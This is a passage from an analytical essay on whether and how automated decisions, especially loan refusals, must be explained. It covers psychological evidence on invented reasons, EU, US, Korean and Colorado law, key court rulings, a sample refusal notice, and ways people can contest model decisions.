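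The effect extends to opinions that matter more than faces. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral issues and secretly reversed the wording of two statements after they had answered. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

Critics have narrowed these conclusions without overturning them. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effect of position appears only in a comparison of many shoppers, which no single shopper could have observed. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position may not have been the immediate cause. If people inspect the stockings from left to right and keep the latest pair unless it seems worse, they will end up choosing a pair on the right, and they can truthfully say that they chose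 by quality. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately on what they are attending to, especially while they are still solving a problem, and make mistakes when they have to reconstruct it later.

The choice-blindness trials involve deliberate deception about a choice that few participants cared about. They prove that people *can* invent sincere reasons, but they do not measure how often people do so when nobody has switched the photograph. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases. People's access to their own reasons apparently depends a good deal on how and when someone asks.

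The problem also arises in professional settings. For a study published in 2003, Mandeep Dhami observed bail hearings in two London courts. Magistrates are supposed to weigh many facts about a defendant, but she could predict most of their decisions with a simple rule that used a few cues, such as whether the prosecution had opposed bail or the police had already imposed conditions. A magistrate who sincerely cited the full range of facts would often have been rationalising.

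### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. They want justifications of algorithmic decisions to refer to beliefs and aims, as justifications of people's decisions do, and think that describing a model's inner architecture often wouldn't help.

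This objection succeeds against demanding a complete account of every weight. It does not show that institutions may give no reasons, because they demand reasons from their human staff. Poor human explanations also do not excuse poor machine ones. Evidence that employers invent reasons for hiring supports publishing the criteria and making interviewers record their scores before they compare candidates, as many employers now do.

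Lazar makes a related reply to arguments like Hinton's. Citizens who question an official decision want to know which procedure the official followed, what evidence was on file, whether similar people were treated similarly, and who authorised the official to decide. An institution can answer these questions from its records, without knowing what the official was thinking. Dhami's magistrates show the limit of this reply, since an official can follow the proper procedure and keep a full file without basing the decision on the evidence in it.

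A loan officer, unlike a model, can also be questioned after giving a reason. If the seasonal worker says that she moved for work, the officer may realise that the moves are irrelevant and change the decision. The bank's formula cannot take her answer into account. But it is much easier to find out which facts affected the formula's result. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect for this reason. An investigator can change one fact and rerun a model thousands of times, while an officer who has already seen the file cannot judge it again as if for the first time.

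More importantly, giving reasons commits a person, like a judge, to applying them in later cases, whereas a letter giving reasons for a formula's decision leaves the formula unchanged. Suppose the officer approves a seasonal worker on gut feeling and then makes up a respectable reason, that moving for work is no sign of bad character. That was not why the officer approved the worker, but colleagues and future applicants can now hold the officer to it. An officer who wants to appear consistent will start to apply it, so the made-up reason can become the real reason for later decisions.

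People can also be sanctioned for giving false reasons. A bank officer who lies about the reasons for a refusal may lose the job, and the fear of that keeps many officers honest. A formula can't be sanctioned, but the bank that uses it can, so the bank has to take responsibility for the reasons, accept the commitment they create, and face the penalty if they turn out to be false.

Finally, one model can repeat a mistake everywhere it is used. Suppose a town has five lenders, and each wrongly refuses 30 per cent of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given good borrower is 0.3⁵, or about 2 in 1,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is 300 in 1,000. Loan officers share prejudices, so the chance with human lenders would be higher than 2 in 1,000, but they also disagree, so an applicant refused by one may be accepted by another. *The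 Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary algorithm is objectionable because using it across a whole sector shuts people out of that sector, even though a single arbitrary refusal may wrong nobody.

Taylor cites Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) for the view that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. The comparison supports this view for a widely used model, because its mistakes affect more people, its stated reasons do not restrain it, and it is cheaper to test. The case is much weaker for a model that one small lender uses to sort a few dozen files.

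### A court, a lender, a scan and a photo tagger

A criminal sentence is a severe harm, and the court imposes it in the public's name on someone who cannot refuse it. When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, he referred to a risk score from COMPAS, whose maker treated the method as a trade secret. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) points out that much else in the common law depends on judges' reasons. Only the legal basis of a decision binds lower courts, appeal courts check the stated reasons for errors, and failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. Lazar adds that courts exclude some evidence even when it bears on the truth, and nobody can tell whether a secret score relies on such evidence. A court therefore owes the defendant a justification for the sentence and a faithful description of any score it used. If it cannot get that description, it should not use the score,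 even if the score is accurate.

A lender owes less, but it should still give the seasonal worker the rule, the reason for it, the facts about her that it used, and access to a person with the power to act on her reply. Vredenburgh notes that the duty is stronger where, for example, people need credit to get an education, and weaker where lenders use a variety of scoring models, because a mistake in one model then does less damage. Demanding the same letter for a 20-euro overdraft would be excessive.

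A medical scan is usually meant to help the person affected. If a network reads chest scans better than radiologists, most patients would rather have its accurate reading than a worse one with reasons. The doctor still has to justify the treatment, and should tell the patient how reliable the network is for people like her and what the alternatives are. An insurer that uses the same output to deny payment owes the patient more justification, because the insurer gains from the denial and the patient may need to fight it.

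Nobody is owed an explanation when a program that sorts holiday photographs labels a husky "wolf", because the owner can correct the label in a second. In 2015, however, Google Photos labelled pictures of two Black people "gorillas". No loan or liberty was at stake, but the label was a grave insult, and a list of the responsible pixels would not have answered it. Google owed an apology, an account of how it had tested the system and on whose faces, and a repair. It apologised promptly. Wired reported in 2018 that Google had made the repair by stopping the program from using the label "gorilla" for any picture, including pictures of gorillas.

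## What the law requires

Several laws require lenders to give the seasonal worker an answer, regardless of the philosophical arguments. If the invented bank is in the European Union, the first three rules in this table concern her directly.

| Law | Who has to answer | What they have to provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 13 to 15 (EU) | Whoever decides about a person by automated means alone | A description of the procedure and principles applied to her data | May 2018 |
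| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | A consumer lender that uses automated processing | A description of the assessment and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputed, probably not before 2 December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Any creditor that refuses credit | The principal reasons | The 1970s |
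| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | A business that offers high-impact AI | The main criteria and principles, as far as technically feasible | 22 January 2026 |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | A business that lets automated tools influence important decisions | Disclosures about adverse outcomes | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

None of these rules requires the bank to show that its reasons were good. Other legal rules do, but they cover fewer cases.

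### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use someone's personal data. Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller has to tell people about automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when the data come from the person and Article 14 when they come from elsewhere. Article 15 entitles the person to ask for the same information at any time.

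Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

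That list does not include an explanation. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide how courts interpret a regulation but create no duties by themselves.

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed, not a right to have an individual decision explained. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it decided a particular case as it did. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller collects data, before any decision has been made, so only the general explanation is possible. Article 15 also applies later, but it uses the same words and refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing,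 which suggests decisions still to come. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in the same year, arguing that information is meaningful only if its recipient can use it, above all to exercise her other rights. They also doubted that the two kinds of account are so separate, since someone who knows a system's rules and inputs can often work out why it produced a particular output. This is true of the loan formula but much less so of a deep network.

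If Wachter and her colleagues were right, it might be enough for the bank to say on its website that it considers income, payment history and residence. Selbst and Powles's reading would require the bank to tell the seasonal worker enough about its decision to refuse her that she could contest it.

### Scores that other companies rely on

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, first dealt with credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the inputs and weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

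The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the result. Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that people may simply approve what a computer recommends because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement Uber described in its decisions to remove drivers from its platform was little more than a symbolic act, so the drivers were entitled to information about those decisions.

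Article 22 clearly covers the bank's refusal of the seasonal worker's application, since nobody there looked at her file. If an employee had read her contracts and reached an independent judgment, the decision would probably fall outside the article. She would then have had a fairer hearing but a weaker claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, referred to as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. The credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough.

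CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to tell her about the logic involved. The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that this did not enable her to understand how the score had come about. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying that the firm had told her enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since losing.

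CK sued again, and an administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the firm should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it disclosed.

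The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK received showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to the refusal of a 10-euro contract. The court pointed out that a right to information would be useless if a controller could supply false information. It asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

The Court of Justice first examined the word "meaningful" in different language versions. It found that the equivalents emphasise usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish, and it treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express their point of view and contest the decision. People cannot do so effectively without understanding the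 reasons for the decision.

The Court concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Paragraph 58 of the judgment defines this as an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The ruling largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, although the right still applies only to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers.

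Under paragraph 59, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough of an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. So the seasonal worker's bank could not just send her the equation for $z$, and a bank with a deep network could not just send a printout of its calculations. Under paragraph 61, the explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the bank used and how, and the bank must provide that explanation however complex its system is. This matters most for deep networks, whose operators might otherwise argue that nobody can explain them.

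Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could decide that it is enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Russell in 2017, shortly after arguing that the law did not require any explanation of individual decisions. But one counterfactual would not always meet the Court's other requirements, because a letter that mentioned only the seasonal worker's income would omit the bank's use of her moves.

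The words "actually applied" mean that the description must be faithful. The Court held that the firm had to explain any difference between the actual profiling and the result it had given CK. The bank would breach the same duty if it secretly replaced its formula but kept sending the old letter.

But CK did not get a general right to check the firm's explanation against other people's scores. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76). The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because national law cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance. This arrangement is sensible when the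 dispute is about whether an explanation matches what the system does, since an authority has a better chance than an applicant of comparing the two.

The Court did not need to consider whether the principles applied to CK were good ones. A firm could comply by telling her accurately and clearly that it marks people down for living in a certain district. She would then have something to contest, but the right to an explanation provides no standard for her, or whoever reviews her case, to judge what counts as a good objection.

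The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in November 2025. Its version would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a lender rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. These changes would make automated refusals easier to defend as lawful, but people would keep the right to contest them. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Commission's amendments to the AI Act, which became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and do not change Article 22.

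### The AI Act's right to explanation

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, contains an explicit right to explanation. Górski notes that legislators added it, as Article 86, late in the drafting process. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. In the loan case, this is the bank, even if another company built the model.

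Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a system's output, so it applies even if a person makes the final decision. In other respects it is narrower than the GDPR. The system must have one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make further exceptions.

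The Act might not cover the bank's formula because it is too simple. Guidelines the Commission published in 2025 suggest that some uses of logistic regression, the kind of model the bank uses, fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. A deep network trained to do the same job would meet that definition.

It is hard to say whether Article 86 already applies. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, which does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to that date. The law firm Steptoe also notes that the 2026 amendments do not change the date for obligations they do not specifically address. On this reading, the right has existed since August.

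But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III of the Act. The amendments postponed the relevant part of that chapter to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Until then, one can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore has nothing to apply to.

The amended Article 111(2) supports this conclusion more strongly. If a high-risk system was placed on the market or put into service before the chapter's date of application, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Any system in use today was put into service before December 2027. If that is the date Article 111(2) refers to, a bank using a high-risk system today does not yet have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, and it may not have to later if the design stays the same. Systems intended for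 use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The wording favours the later date, so Article 86 probably does not apply until the high-risk rules do, even though nobody expressly postponed it. A court could still decide that it applies from the earlier date. The European Union justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank does not need a technical standard to tell a customer why it refused her.

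### The lender's duty from November 2026

The new Consumer Credit Directive, a different EU law, will apply to the seasonal worker sooner, since member states have to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation. Górski reports that the explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision.

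The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so the right still applies when an employee makes the final decision, whereas under the GDPR it may not. If the seasonal worker applied after 20 November and an employee reviewed her file before the bank refused her, she could still ask how the formula had affected the result.

This directive also limits Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) already provides the explanation. That is right for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive does not cover every kind of loan, and the words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 can fill the remaining gaps. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR also provides an explanation for many solely automated decisions. Article 86 will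 therefore probably matter most where a person makes the final decision outside consumer credit, such as when a recruiter relies on a program's ranking of applicants.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before deep learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate, and Congress amended it in 1976 to add the requirement to give reasons. Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less inclined to discriminate. It also hoped that applicants would learn how to improve their credit status and be able to correct any wrong information a lender had used.

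Regulation B requires a creditor to give the applicant a written statement of the specific principal reasons for its decision, or to tell her how to obtain one. It is not enough to say that she failed the creditor's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The official interpretations add that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. Creditors can use a sample form that lists common reasons, but ticking the closest one does not comply if the creditor did not use that factor.

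This detail would matter to an American lender with the same formula as the seasonal worker's bank. The sample form includes "length of residence", but the formula counts changes of address. It would take three points off the score of someone who had moved six times, even if she had then lived at her present address for ten years. The lender would have to add its own wording to the form.

The official interpretations also suggest ways to select the principal reasons from a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. If the typical applicant used earlier as a baseline has those average points, the shortfalls equal the seasonal worker's Shapley shares in log-odds. Her notice should therefore list her changes of address and her missed payment as reasons.

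A second accepted method compares her with applicants who only just passed. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison can change the result. The law lets the lender use either comparison without telling the applicant which one it chose.

The duty explicitly does not include justifying the decision. According to the interpretations, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It has to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she cannot see what this has to do with repaying a loan. The notice is therefore supposed to give the reasons the creditor acted on, whether or not they are good ones.

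The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applies these rules to models that are difficult to interpret. It concludes that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. Lenders that use explanation methods that approximate a model after the fact must be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for some models. Validation is important because these methods can be fooled, as Slack and colleagues showed with deceptive versions of harmful models.

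The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Many of the withdrawals that month concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, according to Steptoe. National Mortgage Professional, a trade publication, reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau restated the duty in a new circular on 5 May 2026, but this would need confirmation from the bureau.

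Withdrawing the 2022 circular did not change lenders' duties, because the circular explained what the act and Regulation B already required. A lender must still give accurate reasons, whatever technology it uses. The withdrawal removed only the regulator's clear warning that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from this duty.

### Laws in South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period before the government imposes fines. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. People affected by these systems should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind the output, as far as technically and reasonably possible. The Court of Justice requires a similar explanation under the GDPR, but does not excuse a controller from giving one because its system is complex. A Korean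 operator with a network it cannot interpret can argue that a better explanation was not feasible.

Colorado's legislature has moved towards disclosure and away from broader regulation. Its 2024 AI Act would have required many organisations to manage the risks of their high-risk systems. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, replacing the act before it could have much effect on practice. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

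The law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, so a person's sign-off does not exempt the decision. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that an "adverse outcome" includes a materially worse price as well as reduced access to an opportunity or service. A borrower who gets a loan at a much higher rate could therefore be covered.

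The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but this date is not certain. According to Skadden, the state's attorney general must complete the required rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could cause a delay.

### Where the law asks for a justification

The seasonal worker's main objection is that moving for work has no bearing on whether she repays. To make this a legal argument, she needs a rule about which considerations a lender may use.

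Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan. The seasonal worker could argue that her addresses are not a financial circumstance, or that they are not relevant in her case. The bank would then have to defend its use of changes of address, perhaps with evidence that they predict default among people who move for work, but it has almost no such evidence. This is the closest European credit law comes to requiring the missing part of the bank's justification, and it would help her more than another explanation of the formula.

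Discrimination law can also require a lender to defend its criteria, but usually only if those criteria disadvantage a protected group. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most such laws do not apply when an AI system sorts people into new classes that do not correlate with protected characteristics. People who often move home may be such a class. But if most of them belonged to an ethnic minority, the bank might have to show that counting their moves served a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

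American credit law has had a similar doctrine, called disparate impact, which requires a lender to show a legitimate business need for a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) reports that the bureau has significantly amended Regulation B in ways that affect this kind of liability. American lenders must still state their reasons, but applicants may find it harder to make lenders defend them.

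### What the bank could write

Suppose the seasonal worker's application comes after 20 November 2026. A notice that tries to meet the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive together could read:

> We have refused your application for a loan. A computer program assessed it, and no member of staff reviewed the result. The program used your yearly income of 36,000 euros, one missed payment and six changes of address to estimate a 3.9 per cent chance that you would repay the loan. We refuse every application with an estimate below 50 per cent. A higher income raises the estimate, while missed payments and changes of address lower it. Your changes of address lowered it most. Without them, the estimate would have been 45.0 per cent, and we would still have refused the loan. Without the changes of address and the missed payment, it would have been 69.0 per cent, and we would have approved the loan.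 With your present record, you would have needed an income of 100,000 euros for approval. You can tell us if any of these facts is wrong, ask a member of staff to explain the assessment, tell us anything you think we should consider, and have the decision reviewed. The person who reviews it can approve the loan. You may also complain to the data protection authority, and we can give you the details of a debt advice service.

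The notice identifies her data and describes the procedure without printing the formula. It gives several counterfactuals, so the bank cannot conceal the effect of her moves by mentioning only her income. It also passes the test of removing the cited facts and running the model again. The law does not prescribe this wording. A cautious bank might leave out some of the percentages, but it would have to include the changes of address to describe the principles it actually applied.

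An American lender could write much less:

> We have refused your application for a loan. Our principal reasons were:
>
> 1. The number of changes of address on your record
> 2. A missed payment on your record

The lender would also have to give its name and address, a standard statement about the ban on discrimination, and the name of the agency that supervises it. If it had used a credit score from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require it to disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was one of them. According to the CFPB's circular, those factors do not replace the lender's own reasons.

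The seasonal worker could answer either notice by sending her work contracts. The European bank would have to let her make her case and review the decision if she asked. Regulation B requires the American lender to state its reasons, but not to reconsider them when she replies.

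## Whether explanations help people contest decisions and catch mistakes

Both notices tell the seasonal worker that her record contains a missed payment. If she never missed one and the bank copied it from the file of another customer with the same name, she would spot the mistake as soon as she read either notice. She would have no way to spot it if the letter said only that an income of 100,000 euros would have been enough.

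Much of the case for requiring explanations depends on somebody using them to find and correct mistakes. This might be the person the decision is about, who knows her own circumstances but cannot change the model's output. It might also be a professional who relies on the model, such as a doctor or loan officer, who can overrule it but has to notice when to do so.

### Contesting a decision and getting a different one next time

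When a bank refuses an application, contestability is the applicant's ability to demand, on stated grounds, that the bank revoke its decision, and recourse is what she can do to get a different decision in future. Huang and Grote argue that each requires different information. An applicant who wants recourse accepts the refusal and trusts the advice that comes with it, while one who contests the refusal thinks the bank made a mistake. The bank may not want to help her prove the mistake, since it could lose customers' trust or face liability.

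For recourse, a seasonal worker who is refused a loan needs to hear about facts she can change. To contest the refusal, she needs to hear about facts that should not have counted, which are often facts nobody can change, such as race or age. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment and the six moves, she has something to dispute, but she has no recourse because she cannot undo the moves. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes. They also warn that recourse advice can mislead, because it implies that the applicant is the one who has to change.

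They distinguish between her having enough evidence to start a review and having enough to overturn the decision. Their definition of contestability requires only enough to start a review, which means evidence of a serious possibility of error.

### Which mistakes a counterfactual reveals

Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A program that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote think Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because which change counts as smallest depends on a disputable measure of distance.

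A counterfactual can expose discrimination only if someone finds it. An employer's model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Changing one characteristic at a time would miss this. With ten characteristics that should not count, each with one alternative value, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations of changes to check. An employer who chooses which results to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

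A model can also go wrong by applying a generally sound pattern to someone it does not fit. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, but would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron often causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual which pattern the model applied, but he needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to see why it does not apply to him. The seasonal worker has the same kind of complaint, but she can see the problem more easily because she only has to know why she moved.

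Counterfactuals are least useful for errors in data or computation. A bank might refuse Aisha a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The figures may be out of date, or the bank may have miscalculated the ratio. If the bank happened to tell her the ratio she needed, she could work out that hers was already lower, but she would not discover the error if it told her about some other fact.

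In the loan case, the mistaken record makes the counterfactual about income misleading as well as unhelpful. The seasonal worker needs an income of 100 only because the formula counts somebody else's missed payment against her. On her true record, 80 would be enough. If she took the letter as advice, she would aim for 20,000 euros a year more than she needed.

Huang and Grote recommend a much simpler approach to such errors: showing people their records and asking them to confirm the contents. This would catch the missed payment, but it would catch a miscalculated ratio only if the bank also showed Aisha the figures used to calculate it.

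### A limited number of questions to the model

Since nobody can say in advance which counterfactual a person will need, Huang and Grote propose that decision subjects choose their own. Each person could submit a limited number of altered applications and see the results. The seasonal worker could try her application without the moves, without the missed payment, and without either. From the results, she would learn that the two facts together led to the rejection, whichever counterfactual the bank would have preferred to send.

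The limit is there partly because answers can give away the model. The bank's formula is an extreme case. Suppose the seasonal worker uses her three questions to change one fact at a time by a single unit, and converts the probabilities to log-odds:

| Application | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | −3.20 | |
| Income of 37 instead of 36 | −3.15 | +0.05 |
| No missed payment | −2.20 | +1.00 |
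| Five moves instead of six | −2.70 | +0.50 |

The changes are the formula's three weights, and simple arithmetic then gives the constant, −1, so she now has the whole model. Copying a deep network would take far more questions, though many people could pool their answers. The bank could protect its formula by replying only "approved" or "refused", but then she would learn less, because removing only the moves or only the missed payment would not change the reply.

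Explanations may also reveal sensitive information about other people. Applicants who understand the model can tailor their applications to it, and Huang and Grote note that people who are already well off are better placed to do this.

People can also easily waste a limited number of questions. Huang and Grote compare a person subject to a decision to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own habits but not which of them matters, while a doctor knows what to ask. So they want case workers to help people choose their questions, either by testing the most likely suspicion first or by spreading the questions over different kinds of facts. This would make the scheme much more expensive than an automatic letter, and they leave open how much expense is reasonable.

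### Which refusals should not stand

Even a suspicious explanation may not show that the model was wrong about the person who received it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives an example from a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. A model refused someone who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a borrower safer, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right. (The researchers had let this model overfit its training records. It was right about 68 per cent of the test cases, when answering "good credit" every time would have been right about 70 per cent.)

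The paper argues that three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision under the decision-maker's own standards. It does not address objections to the standards themselves, such as discrimination, so its criticism of counterfactuals is compatible with Huang and Grote's view that the right counterfactual can expose a discriminatory refusal.

A factual error about the person is one such kind of evidence if correcting it would change the outcome. Correcting the seasonal worker's missed payment would not change it, because her probability of repayment would rise only to 10.0 per cent. Accepting her objection to the moves would not change it either, but doing both would get her the loan. A reviewer who considered her complaints one at a time would reject both, although both are valid.

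A decision-maker should also reconsider when someone produces a relevant fact that the model never used. The paper calls this overruling evidence, and the seasonal worker's contracts are an example. The bank may have assessed the three facts it had about her correctly, since most people with her score default, and still be wrong about her because it did not know her occupation.

The paper supports this with a proof that decision-makers who use more evidence will on average make no more wrong decisions, provided they estimate the odds perfectly with and without it. The paper states this result for any threshold, but the proof works only for a threshold of 50 per cent, like the bank's. Suppose a stricter lender requires more than a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each have a 95 per cent chance. It lends to all of them and expects 5 defaults. New evidence then shows that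 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 90 per cent chance. The lender now refuses those 50, 45 of whom would be expected to repay, so it expects 45 mistakes instead of 5, although refusing someone who would have repaid probably costs it less than a default.

In practice, the bank cannot calculate how much the contracts should change its estimate, because it has hardly any records of seasonal workers. The paper acknowledges that such cases usually end in a negotiation, where the applicant has to persuade the bank that her evidence matters.

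The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models disagree about a person. Suppose the bank trains ten networks on the same records, changing only the random starting weights. All ten are equally accurate overall, but seven would refuse a certain applicant and three would approve him. If the facts in his application warrant a refusal, three of the networks are wrong about him. If they warrant an approval, seven are wrong. A network picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about him. In general,

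$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

If the bank picks a network at random, before anyone knows what that network will decide, the chance of a wrong decision is at least 30 per cent. That figure is not the chance that the applicant's refusal is wrong, because if a refusal is warranted, every network that refuses him is right. He still has a good complaint, because the bank had no better reason to use a network that refused him than one that approved him. That complaint seems enough to start a review but not to decide its outcome.

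Agreement between the networks would not show that a refusal was correct either. If all ten refused the seasonal worker, the bound would be zero, even though she would have repaid. They could all make this mistake because they learned from the same records, which contain hardly anyone like her.

The paper recommends telling people how many of the models reached each decision in their case. The models must be a random sample of the plausible ones, chosen without reference to the person, since otherwise the bank could pick ten that agree. Training them costs money, and each would have to meet the same fairness standards as the model in use.

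### When an explanation makes people agree

Professionals who use a model have to follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. An explanation could help them do both, or it could instead make all the advice more convincing.

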